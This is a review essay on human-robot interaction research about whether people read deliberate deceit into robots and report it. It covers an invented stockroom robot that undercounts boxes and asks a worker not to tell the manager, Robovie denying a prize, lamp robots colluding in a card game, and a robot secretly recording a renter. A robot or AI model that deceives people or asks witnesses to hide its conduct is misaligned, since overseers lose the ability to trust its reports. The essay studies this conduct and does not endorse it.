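# Whether people think a robot means to deceive them, and whether that makes them report it

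## What counts as deceit by a robot, and what counts as reporting it

Robot deception is a topic in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with one another. A robot may give a false answer, cheat in a game or ask a witness to keep quiet. Engineers and ethicists ask when anyone should build such a robot. Psychologists ask whether people see it as a deliberate deceiver, a broken machine or somebody's tool, and whether they then tell anyone.

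An invented example helps distinguish the terms. Forty boxes arrive in a stockroom, and the robot that logs deliveries enters thirty-six. When a worker who watched all forty arrive looks from the boxes to the screen, the robot says, "Don't tell the manager."

### A false count, a lie, a deception

The number on the screen is false, whatever went on inside the robot, but that alone doesn't make it a lie. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement she believes to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false, so a person who says something true still lies if she believes it is false and intends to deceive.

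A stock record easily meets some of these conditions. Written entries count as statements, since people can lie in writing, as on tax returns, and the manager who will read the log is the addressee. The requirement that the speaker disbelieve the statement is harder to meet. Suppose a pallet hid four boxes from the robot's camera, so that its memory holds thirty-six, the same number as the record. Then the record is an honest mistake, to the extent that a robot can be honest. *Deception detection in educational AI*, a study of Japanese middle-school students and robots, likewise counts a robot's claim as a lie only if it contradicts both the truth and what the robot currently knows. What a robot knows is easier to check than what a person knows, because an engineer could look up the stored count, though the worker in the stockroom can't.

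An intention to deceive is even harder to attribute to a robot. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, notes that on most accounts acting intentionally requires a desire, or something like one, and some awareness of what one is bringing about. He grants robots informational states and goals in a thin sense, but advises caution with richer words such as "wants".

Ordinary speakers seem to use the word "lie" in roughly the way philosophers do. Kneer describes a 1981 experiment in which Coleman and Kay varied whether a claim was false, whether the speaker believed it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. Whether people called the claim a lie depended most on whether the speaker believed it false and least on whether it was false. In Kneer's own experiment, a hotel receptionist, human or robot, tells a guest that the manager is out while thinking she is in. In one version the manager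 has just left, so the statement is true. Most people who read that version called the statement a lie, though fewer than a fifth said the receptionist had actually deceived the guest.

That gap exists because you haven't deceived someone unless they come to believe something false. If the manager counts the boxes herself and never believes what the screen shows, nobody has deceived her, though somebody may have tried to.

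Writers disagree about whether deception also requires intention. Many of the philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think it does, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, disagree and focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. For example, birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of a species they know to be inedible, though the butterfly intends nothing. Similarly, some people with dementia take a therapy doll for a real baby, though its makers designed it as a toy. Sorell and Draper, whom Sharkey and Sharkey criticise, count only the intentional creation of false beliefs as deception.

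The wide sense of "deception" is more useful for studying witnesses. In this sense, a robot deceives someone when its behaviour leads them to a false belief, whether or not it intends to. Witnesses can then disagree about whether the robot meant to make someone believe something false. A robot with a blocked camera, for example, can deceive the manager in the wide sense without lying to her.

"Don't tell the manager" is a command, so on the traditional definition it can't be a lie. It can still serve a deception, because people also deceive with commands, gestures and silence. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi of experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI), uses an older division between showing the false and hiding the truth. The log entry shows something false, and the secrecy request helps to hide the truth. If the robot has some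 goal in undercounting, it also conceals that goal. The philosopher John Danaher calls this hidden state deception. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* discusses his worry that users who discover such concealment may feel betrayed.

The stockroom differs from most laboratory studies because the robot deceives the manager and the worker only watches. The 16 experiments that Esposito and colleagues reviewed concern people whom a robot had itself misled, because the review left out studies in which participants observed imaginary robots deceiving third parties. A bystander lacks the grievance of someone who has lost a game to a cheating robot, and has to decide whether the deception is any of her business.

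### What the worker may think she saw

She may think the robot registered forty boxes, wanted the manager to believe there were thirty-six, and asked for silence so that the manager would keep believing it. She would then be attributing intent to the robot, which an observer can do whether or not the robot has any purposes. She may instead favor the malfunction explanation, that the scanner skipped four labels and the speech software produced a sentence meant for another situation. Or she may accept the third-party explanation, that a person is using the robot to deceive, perhaps a colleague who steals stock and has altered the software.

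Some scholars accept the third-party explanation on principle. Esposito and colleagues argue that a robot cannot technically deceive, because it is only an instrument and the humans who develop it bear the responsibility. *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reviews a similar argument that likens social robots to puppets, which an audience treats as if they were agents. These are claims about where responsibility really lies, and a witness may never have considered them. But lay people sometimes reach the same conclusion. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), a news item about an opinion survey, reports that people usually blame third parties such as developers for robot deceptions they find unacceptable.

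The third-party explanation attributes the deceit to a person instead of the robot. A questionnaire that asks only "was there an intention to deceive?" can therefore get a yes both from someone who thinks the robot meant to deceive and from someone who thinks a person used it to deceive. People can also combine the explanations. The worker might suppose that a programmer told the robot to keep recorded losses low, and that the robot came up with undercounting by itself.

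The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the standard vocabulary for such differences. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (2019) summarises his three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one reasons from causes, as when one expects heated water to boil. From the design stance, one assumes that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do. From the intentional stance, according to a passage by Dennett quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and desire, given its place in the world and its purpose. One then predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

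A worker who takes the design stance towards the robot would expect more short counts when labels are torn or boxes stand behind a pallet, whoever is in the room. If she takes the intentional stance, she would expect accurate counts while the manager is there and short ones after the manager leaves. A worker who suspects the thieving colleague takes the intentional stance towards him and the design stance towards the robot.

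### Why "it wanted to" settles little

Suppose she later says, "It wanted to hide them." She may believe that the robot has wants, but her words don't establish that she does. In Dennett's account, taking the intentional stance means explaining and predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. Heider and Simmel found that people describe geometrical shapes moving on a screen in terms of wants, though nobody supposes these people think the shapes have minds.

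Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, thinks that researchers have drawn the wrong lesson from this. On his analysis, attributing a want to a robot, in the full sense of "attribute", means believing that the robot has it, but people can talk about a robot's wants without that belief. Someone who says "it wanted to" may believe that the robot really has wants (realism). She may be speaking as if about a character in a story (fictionalism), or she may mean that something non-mental, such as a target value in the software, makes the sentence true (reductionism). Or she may accept the want as a working assumption because it helps her predict what the robot will do next. People with any of these four views might tick the same box on a questionnaire.

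Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, also worries that participants may work out the attribution when the questionnaire asks for it, instead of reporting one they had already made. Researchers still dispute how literally people mean such words. This may not matter much for predicting what a robot will do, and Datteri quotes two researchers who know of no evidence that it does. But accusing a robot is different from predicting its behavior. A worker can use "it wants the boxes" to guess where the next shortfall will come and still feel silly saying it to her manager.

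Disagreement over what counts as deception has caused problems for measurement. *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, found that studies differ considerably in how they describe and approach such attribution. In one method, researchers show people photographs of a robot looking at three coins and ask whether it thinks it deserves more or is just counting. Terada and Ito, in a 2010 study, instead took a player's report of feeling deceived as a sign that the player attributed intention to the robot. That inference works only if deception requires intention. Under Sharkey and Sharkey's wider usage, a player could feel deceived by a robot she considers mindless, and the measure would wrongly count her as attributing intention to it.

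Mind perception is the more general matter of how much of a mind people ascribe to a thing. Psychologists commonly divide it into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. A person can rate a robot high on agency and low on experience, but neither rating determines how she will interpret a particular act. The worker may think the robot is quite able to plan and still blame a dirty lens for the missing four boxes. How people interpret an act could also affect how much of a mind they ascribe to the robot. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Kuester varied whether robots caused harm on purpose or by accident and measured how people perceived the robots' minds.

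### What counts as reporting

Reporting means telling someone with the power to act about a robot's wrongdoing, whether unprompted or in answer to a question. Whistleblowing is narrower. *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2025) uses Near and Miceli's 1985 definition, in which present or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act on them. Telling the compliance department is internal whistleblowing, and telling the press or the authorities is external. A delivery driver who noticed the short count and mentioned it to the manager would be reporting but not whistleblowing, because she isn't a member of the organisation.

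The worker belongs to the organisation, so she could be a whistleblower, though not a typical one. Whistleblowers usually expose something their employer is doing, and here the employer is losing boxes. Whether she counts as one also depends on how she interprets the robot's behaviour. Her message to the manager is a maintenance request if she thinks the scanner is dirty, but an accusation against a person if she suspects her colleague. An experimenter can't distinguish the two just by counting messages, and needs to record what the worker said or ask her why she spoke.

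Studies often run together four things a witness might do:

- She goes to the manager of her own accord. She has to decide that the matter is worth raising, find the moment and accept whatever follows.
- The manager asks, "Did everything arrive?", and she answers. Silence has become expensive. Before the question she was only leaving something out, and on the traditional definition there are no lies of omission. If she now says yes, she lies.
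- She tells a researcher that she would report such a robot. This costs her nothing, and nobody finds out whether she would have done it.
- She switches the robot off, blocks its way or asks for another one. That may stop the undercounting, but the manager may never learn of it, and a person might do the same with a robot she thinks is merely broken.

Evidence about one kind of reporting is weak evidence about the others. Someone who would never raise the matter herself may answer truthfully when the manager asks, so a study that measured only her answer would wrongly suggest that she was willing to come forward.

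### From behaviour to report

In the usual account of reporting, the robot does something, and a witness judges that it meant to, blames it, and therefore reports it. Researchers who test such a sequence look for mediation, meaning that one thing affects another through a third. Here the claim would be that the undercounting and the secrecy request increase reporting by increasing perceived intent.

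The sequence can stop at any step. The worker may notice the undercounting but attribute it to the lens. She may see intent but assign no blame, either because the lie seems justified to her or because, as Kneer notes, people might consider robots inappropriate targets of blame. Or she may blame the robot but say nothing, out of loyalty or because she doubts that anyone will listen.

Fischer and Gollwitzer studied the last step in a setting without robots. They asked 724 people to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that discharges patients too early, and to choose whether to disclose the practice. Participants who judged the practice more wrong chose disclosure more often, but the correlation was only .20, so judgements of wrongness accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the choice. This was a vignette study, in which people respond to a described scenario, so it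 measured what they said they would do. Judging a hospital's practice wrong is also not quite the same as blaming a robot. Still, if the link is about as weak for robots, a signal that makes a robot look much more deliberate could have little effect on reporting.

The worker may tell the manager about the missing boxes without first deciding that the robot meant to deceive her, simply because someone has to pay for them. The secrecy request could also prompt her to report by alerting her that there is something the manager would want to know. Or she may decide to report first, and then describe the robot as more deliberate than it initially seemed to her because that makes the report easier to defend. A study that measures perceived intent and reporting in one sitting, and finds that they rise together, can't rule this out. It would help to vary the robot's apparent intent while keeping the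 loss at four boxes, and then count how many people actually go to the manager.

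## The view that people read deliberate deceit into robots

People will report a robot for deceiving on purpose only if they can believe that it would. In several experiments, people have said that a robot lied to them, schemed against them or set them up, sometimes without being asked anything that invited the accusation. They said so even though a robot has no use for stolen stock or a cash prize, and most adults know that somebody programmed it. These experiments support the view that people judge a deceptive robot much as they judge a deceptive person, by what it seemed to know, what it said and what resulted.

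### The receptionist who says the manager is out

Kneer wrote his story of the hotel receptionist to test whether people judge a robot and a human differently for telling the same lie. He preregistered the experiment, setting rules such as whom to exclude in advance. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He excluded non-native English speakers and anyone who rushed, failed an attention check or misunderstood the story, which left 333 people.

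The receptionist, Ken, is either an employee of several years or an advanced AI robot that can make its own decisions. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, spends Monday afternoons on paperwork and does not want visitors. Ken says she is out, which is false in half the versions and true by accident in the others.

Each participant read one of the four stories and answered yes or no to whether Ken had lied, had intended to deceive the guest, and had actually deceived the guest. They also rated how much blame he deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. Kneer reports the percentages for lying, and the other figures below are calculated from his regression coefficients.

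| Ken's statement | Receptionist | Lied | Intended to deceive | Actually deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Human | 92% | 83% | 98% |
| False | Robot | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| True by accident | Human | 75% | 97% | 16% |
| True by accident | Robot | 64% | 78% | 18% |

When the statement was false, people were about as likely to see intent to deceive in the robot receptionist as in the human one (φ = 0.03, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). When the statement happened to be true, they were more likely to see intent in the human (φ = 0.28). But about two-thirds of that gap comes from a rise in the human's figure, which is hard to explain, so the gap is weak evidence that people are reluctant to see intent in a robot. The gap in lying judgements for true statements was smaller (φ = 0.13) and not statistically significant.

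Blame also hardly depended on whether Ken was a human or a robot. Going by Kneer's test statistics, this accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in blame, while whether Ken's statement was false accounted for about 5 per cent. Participants blamed both the human and the robot less when the statement happened to be true. Kneer contrasts this similar treatment with studies by Malle and colleagues, whose participants thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

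A participant who says yes to "Did Ken intend to deceive the hotel guest?" may be speaking loosely, as people do about shapes on a screen. Kneer partly answers this objection by citing an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which most participants declined to put a machine's "knowledge" in scare quotes when given the option. In another experiment he describes, participants were willing to call a machine's painting art but would not say that the machine had wanted to paint it. Neither experiment was about deceit, but they suggest that people don't just apply mental words to machines out of habit.

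A more serious limitation is that Kneer wrote the robot's state of mind into the story. Participants read that Ken thinks Mary is in her office, so they never had to consider whether a sensor had failed to register her. They also could not answer that Mary had set the robot up to turn guests away, which would be a natural guess about a real hotel robot. So the experiment gives good evidence that people will call a robot a liar and blame it if they accept that it believes one thing and says another, but much less evidence about how often they would accept this of a robot they met.

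### The robot that kept the prize

*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports how 40 undergraduates reacted when Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels, wrongly denied them a 20-dollar prize. Each student spent about 15 minutes with Robovie while a hidden operator controlled its speech and movement. The students had to work out the robot's state of mind for themselves.

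The researchers first had Robovie act friendly towards the student. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the full script, in which Robovie offered to shake hands, talked about bonsai trees and complimented the student's shoes. At one point an experimenter contradicted Robovie about where the trees came from, then remembered that it was right and apologised. This suggested that the robot was competent, but for about a third of the students its arm failed to rise properly for the handshake.

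The student then played a scavenger hunt, choosing a card that listed 20 items and trying to spot at least seven of them in the room in two minutes while Robovie kept count. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven. The experimenter left, and when the time was up Robovie said the student had found only five and had not won.

The operator had answers ready for students who objected. Robovie could say that it never made mistakes like that, that the student had seemed nervous, or that it alone was responsible for the decision. If a student suggested a malfunction, Robovie replied that it had done this with many undergraduates and had never been wrong. If a student asked which items it had counted, it said it had tracked only the number. A second experimenter ended the argument once it was settled or going in circles, or when the student raised their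 voice or said nothing for ten seconds.

Coders marked a student's statement as accusatory if it claimed that Robovie was misleading the student on purpose, for instance by lying or rigging the test. University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), a press release, reports that some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating. Nobody had asked them whether it was. However, the researchers had scripted Robovie to deny that it was malfunctioning whenever a student suggested it. A person who hears a machine deny that it could ever be wrong may call it a liar just out of exasperation.

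Afterwards each student had a 50-minute interview. The interviewer asked whether Robovie could think, have feelings, be a friend and have free will, and then asked about the lost money. The student rated how responsible and how accountable Robovie was, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The student also rated a human who had done the same thing and a vending machine that had failed to give change.

Of the 40 students, 26 (65 per cent) held Robovie morally accountable to at least some degree. With so small a sample, the share among students in general could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths. As a group, the students held Robovie less accountable than they would a human but more accountable than the vending machine. Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, a report for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds that about three-quarters thought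 Robovie could think. Half thought it was conscious, and about 30 per cent thought it had emotions.

The interviewer never asked whether Robovie had meant to deceive, so the 65 per cent can't be read as the share of students who saw a deliberate cheat. One student said of Robovie, "he chose to fail me", and added that nobody had told it to. Another accepted something like the malfunction explanation, saying that Robovie had made a mistake, but still put its responsibility at six or seven, which is nearly full blame. Others hesitated for reasons unrelated to a fault. One was unsure how accountable Robovie could be without knowing what its programmers had told it to do, and another felt too nervous around the robot to have argued properly.

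The student who said that nobody had told Robovie to do it was mistaken, because the researchers had decided the outcome before the game began. The third-party explanation was true in every session, and near the end the interviewer asked directly whether the student believed that a person at a computer was controlling the robot. People who write about robots for a living use the same language as the students. For example, Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes what Robovie did "before it lied".

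### Two lamps and a card game

Robovie has arms and makes conversation, which might explain why students quarrelled with it as they would with a person. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel used two robots that looked like desk lamps and could not speak. Their 48 participants, mostly in their twenties, played ten rounds of Find the Lady on a tablet. In each round they bet a chocolate coin on which of three shuffled cards was the ace.

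The two robots, the Dealer and the Advisor, were lamps operated by a researcher in another room. The Dealer played against the participant and swayed over the tablet while the cards moved. The Advisor pressed one of three buttons to recommend a card. When the participant won, the Advisor bobbed up and down and the Dealer drooped. Participants could ignore the advice, but only one person in each group tested it.

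For 24 participants the Advisor was right in all ten rounds. For the other 24 it was right in the first nine and wrong in the last, a double-or-nothing bet, so they lost everything they had won. The two lamps then turned towards each other and did the winning gesture together. The researchers called this the collusion condition but left collusion out of the questionnaires so that participants could still think the Advisor had made an error.

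The interviews began with open questions, such as what the participant had thought of the robots. Of the 24 people in the collusion condition, 18 brought up the robots' intentions. Sixteen said that the Advisor, a robot lamp that had given them one wrong tip, had worked with the Dealer to deceive them; one said "it was their plan all along". The other two called the bad tip a mistake. Nobody in the other condition discussed the robots' intentions. These sixteen described a plot without anyone asking them about one, which largely answers Páez's worry that participants work out an attribution only because a questionnaire demands it.

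The questionnaire results are less decisive. Participants arranged circles on a screen to show how close the three players were to one another, and those in the collusion condition placed the two robots closer together (t = 1.9). They also rated the Advisor as less warm (t = 1.8). Heimann Saadon and colleagues report p = .05 for both comparisons, but a two-sided test on a sample this size needs a t of about 2.0 to reach that level, so both results fall slightly short.

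Attitudes towards robots in general differed more. The collusion group was more negative by about one standard deviation on two of three subscales, which covered interaction with robots and robots' influence on society. On the third, which covered emotions in dealing with robots, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants gave these ratings immediately after the loss, and the researchers caution that the effect may be temporary.

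Participants in the collusion condition also rated the Advisor as less competent (t = 2.23). This does not fit well with the idea that they saw it as a successful deceiver, since a robot that planned to win someone's trust over nine rounds and exploit it in the tenth would have carried out its plan well. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that participants were too angry to give the Advisor credit for cleverness. Participants may also have taken "competent" to mean good at giving advice, in which case the Advisor had failed whether or not it did so deliberately.

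It is unclear from this design what made people suspect a plot, because participants in the collusion condition got a wrong tip, lost all their coins and watched the robots celebrate, while those in the other condition experienced none of these. A group that received the same bad tip without the shared celebration would have shown how many people suspect a plot from the error alone. The choice of game may also have encouraged suspicion. Find the Lady is an old street swindle in which the dealer's accomplice often poses as a friendly bystander, so a player who knows it already has a reason to suspect the Advisor. The researchers also acknowledge that the interviewers' expectations, or participants' wish to be helpful, could have influenced the interviews.

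Even so, a sequence of well-timed movements by the lamps was enough to make people suspect deceit, at least if they had just lost all their coins. This makes it hard to argue that people suspect deceit only when a machine looks or talks like a person.

### Harmful intent and a lesser mind

Moral typecasting theory predicts that people who think a robot is plotting will also credit it with more of a mind, because it holds that people see whoever acts in a moral situation, for good or ill, as highly capable of planning and acting. Research on dehumanisation suggests the opposite, since people often deny human qualities to those who do wrong. Swiderska and Kuester tested these predictions against each other in three experiments about a robot that harms an old man.

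In the first experiment, 125 people read about a care robot that either attacked a man when he tripped or failed to support him. Readers ascribed less agency (about 5 per cent of the variance) and less consciousness to the attacking robot, with no reliable difference in capacity to feel. In the second, 112 people saw still images in which the robot swung a club at the man, stretched out its arms to him or did nothing. In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. Viewers ascribed less agency, consciousness and capacity to feel to the attacker than to the helper, with the largest difference in agency, at 16 per cent of the variance.

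Yet the same viewers thought the attack was more deliberate than the help. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), the kick averaged 6.3 and the rescue 4.5, with no reliable difference between robots and humans. Ratings of the images followed the same order, averaging 5.9 for the club attack and 4.7 for the outstretched arms. A researcher who measured only how much mind people ascribed to the attacking robot might wrongly conclude that they thought it had acted unintentionally.

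Part of the violent robot's lower scores may come from the questionnaire. One of the seven items for agency asks whether the robot understands right from wrong, and someone could mark a violent robot down on that item because it was violent. The lower scores also depend on what the violent robot is compared with. In the image experiment, viewers rated the attacker's capacity to feel at 2.7 out of 7, the helper's at 3.4 and the motionless robot's at 2.4. The attacker scored no lower than the motionless robot, so the gap between attacker and helper seems to come more from helping raising the rating than from harm lowering it. The same could also be true of the animations, which included no neutral robot.

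Deceit may affect ratings of a robot's mind differently than violence does, because a robot needs some grasp of what a person believes to deceive him, but not to kick him. Heimann Saadon and colleagues cite a study in which players credited a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors with greater mental abilities than an honest one, the opposite of what Swiderska and Kuester found for attackers. It is therefore safest to measure perceived intent directly rather than infer it from ratings of mind.

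Swiderska and Kuester also found that viewers thought the old man suffered slightly less when the other figure was a robot than when it was a human (5.7 against 6.1 out of 7). The analysis was exploratory and covered the rescues as well as the attacks. If the finding holds up, witnesses might see full intent in a robot and still think less harm had been done, which could weaken their reason to tell anyone.

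### Judging a story and losing to a robot

The experiments with stories give evidence of how people apply words like "lie", "intended" and "blame" after being told what happened. Kneer's participants applied them to a robot almost exactly as they did to a person. Like people reading the vignettes in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, they judged events from outside, with nothing of their own at stake. The worker in the stockroom is in a similar position, since she loses nothing when the count is short. But the narrator told Kneer's participants what the robot thought, which nobody does for her.

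Small differences in a story can also greatly change people's answers. When Swiderska and Kuester described their care robot's attack in writing, readers rated its intentionality only 2.9 out of 7, not reliably higher than when the robot merely failed to catch the man. Half the versions mentioned the robot's inner states as well as its actions, which made no reliable difference. By contrast, about four in five of Kneer's readers thought the robot receptionist meant to deceive. The two groups answered different questions about different acts, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Still, it would be rash to treat Kneer's figures as the rate at which people see intent in robots generally. He calls for further tests with other scenarios and with robots physically present.

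No narrator tells people who lose to a robot what it intended, so they infer its intentions from what it does. The card players' interviews show that many will infer a deliberate scheme. People who have just lost something may also want someone to be angry with. Nobody has shown that an onlooker with no coins at stake would be as quick to suspect a plot after watching the same final round. In both live experiments, the researchers also designed the robots to behave in ways that favoured suspicion. Robovie issued denials and the lamps celebrated together, neither of which would accompany an ordinary miscount in a stockroom.

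Unlike a reader, Robovie's students could also take the matter to a human. If a student asked for the experimenter, the operator had a reply ready that there was no need, since Robovie was responsible for the decision. Some students persisted. One told Robovie that he or she would take its word for it, but also planned to talk to "the lady". Kahn and colleagues also had a code for anything students said to the second experimenter. Their example is the remark that Robovie had said the student didn't find enough items to win. This comes close to unprompted reporting, though the student had 20 dollars to recover. The remark contains no accusation, and a student could make it while believing either that Robovie had cheated or that it couldn't count.

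## The view that people see a fault, or a person behind the machine

Most people have seen a printer show an out-of-paper error when it had paper, but few have dealt with a machine that tried to deceive them. When a machine does something cunning, a person has usually arranged it, as the researchers had with Robovie. On this view, the accusations of lying and plotting came from unusual staging, and someone who gets a false answer from an ordinary robot will suspect a fault or a human culprit well before suspecting the robot.

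*Seeing Minds in Others*, a paper on whether people credit robot-like agents with preferences, gives a reason to expect people to see a fault or a person behind the machine. People generally believe that machines run on pre-programmed behaviours. When they doubt that an act was intentional, they become less likely to explain it by the machine's beliefs and desires (the intentional stance) and more likely to explain it by how the machine was designed to work (the design stance). *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* adds that when researchers ask people how much they trust a robot, a sizable share answer that words like "intention" and "benevolence" don't apply to it. These questions were about trust in general, though, and people may think differently once a robot has misled them.

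### A warning about police who weren't there

The best-known experiment supporting the malfunction explanation comes from *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023), a Georgia Institute of Technology study of how a robot might win back trust after deceiving someone. In it, 341 people online and 20 in the laboratory drove a simulated car with a robot assistant. Each driver was rushing a friend to hospital, and the friend would die if the trip took too long. As the engine started, the assistant said that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised keeping under the 20 mph speed limit. On arrival, the drivers learned that there had been no police and, following a script, asked the robot why it had given them false information.

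The robot then gave one of five replies, chosen at random. Three admitted the deception. The first of these only apologised for it, the second begged the driver's forgiveness, and the third explained that the robot had expected her to drive recklessly in her emotional state. The fourth reply was just "I am sorry." The fifth only announced that she had arrived. Drivers rated their trust in the robot before the trip and again after the reply.

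No reply restored trust completely, but "I am sorry" restored more of it than the other four. The researchers' explanation is that people assume false information from a robot is a system error, and a plain apology doesn't change that assumption. In their view, people will see it as deception only if they are told explicitly that the robot deceived them.

How people drove fits this explanation. In the laboratory, 45 per cent of drivers didn't speed, often because the robot seemed to know more about the situation than they did. People with the assistant were about 3.5 times as likely to stay under the limit as people who drove without one. Someone who defers to a sensor may well blame the sensor when it is wrong. Still, drivers' deference to the robot before the trip doesn't show what they concluded afterwards.

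Drivers trusted the robot more after a plain apology than after an admission of lying. This suggests that some of them weren't certain the robot had lied, but it doesn't show that they assumed an error. Suppose a driver would trust the robot at 60 out of 100 if she were sure it had made an error, and at 20 if she were sure it had lied. An admission puts her at 20. After a plain apology, her trust should be about the average of 60 and 20, weighted by how likely she thinks each explanation is. That is about 56 if she puts the chance of a lie at 10 per cent, and 24 if she puts it at 90 per cent. Her trust should therefore be higher after the plain apology unless she is certain the robot lied.

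The numbers here are invented, but the idea behind them has some support. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) found that trust is harder to repair after a choice than after an error.

The driving study would have been a better test with a sixth reply, in which the robot blamed a faulty sensor. If drivers already assume an error, that reply should leave their trust about where "I am sorry" leaves it. If trust rose instead, they had been suspicious. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo et al., 2019) used a design closer to this. Its robot promised not to use a power-up against its human opponent in a game, used it anyway and then tried to make amends. The study varied how the robot framed the broken promise separately from how it tried to repair trust, whereas every admission of deceit in the driving study came with an apology.

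An assumed error also can't explain two results. "I am sorry" worked better than the reply that only announced the arrival, though both leave a driver free to believe in an error, so the apology itself must have had some effect. The second result is that not admitting guilt can help people as well as machines. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* cites a 2017 study by Fuoli and colleagues in which denial repaired trust in an organisation more than apology did, despite strong evidence of guilt. People don't assume that organisations can only malfunction, so that assumption can't explain why denial worked better.

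People don't always need to be told that a robot means to deceive them. The two lamps in the card game told the players nothing, yet most of the people they cheated described a plot. The police warning was much easier to excuse as a mistake, because a patrol car can drive away, a sensor can misread a parked van, and the driver never saw the robot gain anything by being wrong. People probably assume an error when one is plausible and nobody visibly profits. That would cover many false statements by real robots, including a short count in a stockroom with torn labels.

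### Naming another deceiver

The driving study offered no human to blame, but *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero et al., 2024) asked directly whether a human was to blame. Rosero and colleagues took three kinds of deception from Danaher and wrote a short story for each. In hidden state deception, a robot conceals its abilities or goals. In external state deception, it misrepresents or omits something about the outside world. In superficial state deception, it feigns a capacity or internal state it lacks.

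In the external story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago and that hearing this may hurt her, and it tells her he will be home soon. In the hidden story, Alex rents a holiday house in an area with a recent string of robberies. A robot housekeeper there appears only to clean, but it is also recording video while Alex is in the house. In the superficial story, researchers have introduced a robot co-worker that cannot feel anything to a home goods shop. While carrying a couch with a colleague, Anita, the robot says it will be really sore tomorrow. She tells it to stop and gets someone else to help.

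Rosero and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept 498 of them, each of whom read one story. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts in the article.

| What the robot did | Called it deceptive | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Mean approval (−100 to 100) | Named another deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told Maria her husband would be home soon | 55% | 62 | 23 | 22% |
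| Secretly recorded video in the rented house | 73% | 78 | −75 | 80% |
| Complained of soreness it could not feel | 55% | 60 | −39 | 26% |

Which story people read accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in approval but only 6 per cent of the variation in how deceptive the behaviour seemed. Readers thought the lie to Maria slightly more deceptive than the complaint about soreness, but approved of it far more. Of those who read about Maria, 58 per cent justified the lie as sparing her feelings or preventing harm. Something similar may have happened in the driving study, where the reply that gave a protective reason did best among those that admitted lying.

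The last column shows responses to the question of whether "anyone else" in the story had engaged in deception. For the hidden camera, 129 of 161 people (80 per cent) named someone else, although the article's discussion puts the figure at 85 per cent. Of those 129, 111 named the owner or manager of the house, 16 named the robot's programmer or creator, and 2 named other people. The remaining 32 named nobody else.

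This four-in-five share is the best direct evidence that people will see a person behind a robot's deception. But the question used the words "anyone else", so readers could add another deceiver without withdrawing anything they had said about the robot. In the same group, 117 people had called the robot's behaviour deceptive, so at least 85 of the 161 must have given both answers. The counts don't support the abstract's conclusion that people see this deception as coming more from the designers than from the robot, because few readers mentioned designers and nobody asked them to weigh a designer against the robot.

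Disapproval alone doesn't make people look for a human culprit either. People disapproved of the robot that complained of soreness, yet only about a quarter named another deceiver, and 17 of those named Anita or the other shop workers. The rented house may differ because an absent owner has an obvious use for the recordings. Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, as Rosero and colleagues acknowledge, so the study can't separate the effect of hiding a camera from the effect of having a landlord. The stockroom story resembles Maria's because the robot misstates a fact about the world, but it also resembles the rented house story because somebody could profit. A version of Maria's story in which her nephew wants the truth kept from her would help show which resemblance matters.

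Not everyone who knows that somebody programmed a robot accuses the programmer. When asked how they would justify what the robot did, 46 of the people who read the shop story mentioned its programming or said that a robot cannot deceive. According to Rosero and colleagues, 62 per cent of that story's readers who believed the robot was programmed named no other deceiver. The figure for Maria's story was 43 per cent, though only 14 of its readers mentioned programming or said that a robot cannot deceive.

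Rosero and colleagues connect this with research on indirect action, in which someone does harm through an intermediary and escapes some of the blame. In one experiment they describe, students studying for an exam received harsh feedback on a screen. They blamed a preprogrammed AI agent less than an avatar they believed represented a person responding live from another room. Someone who witnesses a robot doing harm could therefore end up not fully blaming anyone, because the robot only did what its program required and the programmer wasn't there.

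In one case outside the laboratory, humans were so obviously responsible that the people affected probably didn't feel betrayed by the robot. During testing, iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum cleaners captured images of people at home, including young children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images for use as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. iRobot said that the people concerned had agreed to the recording.

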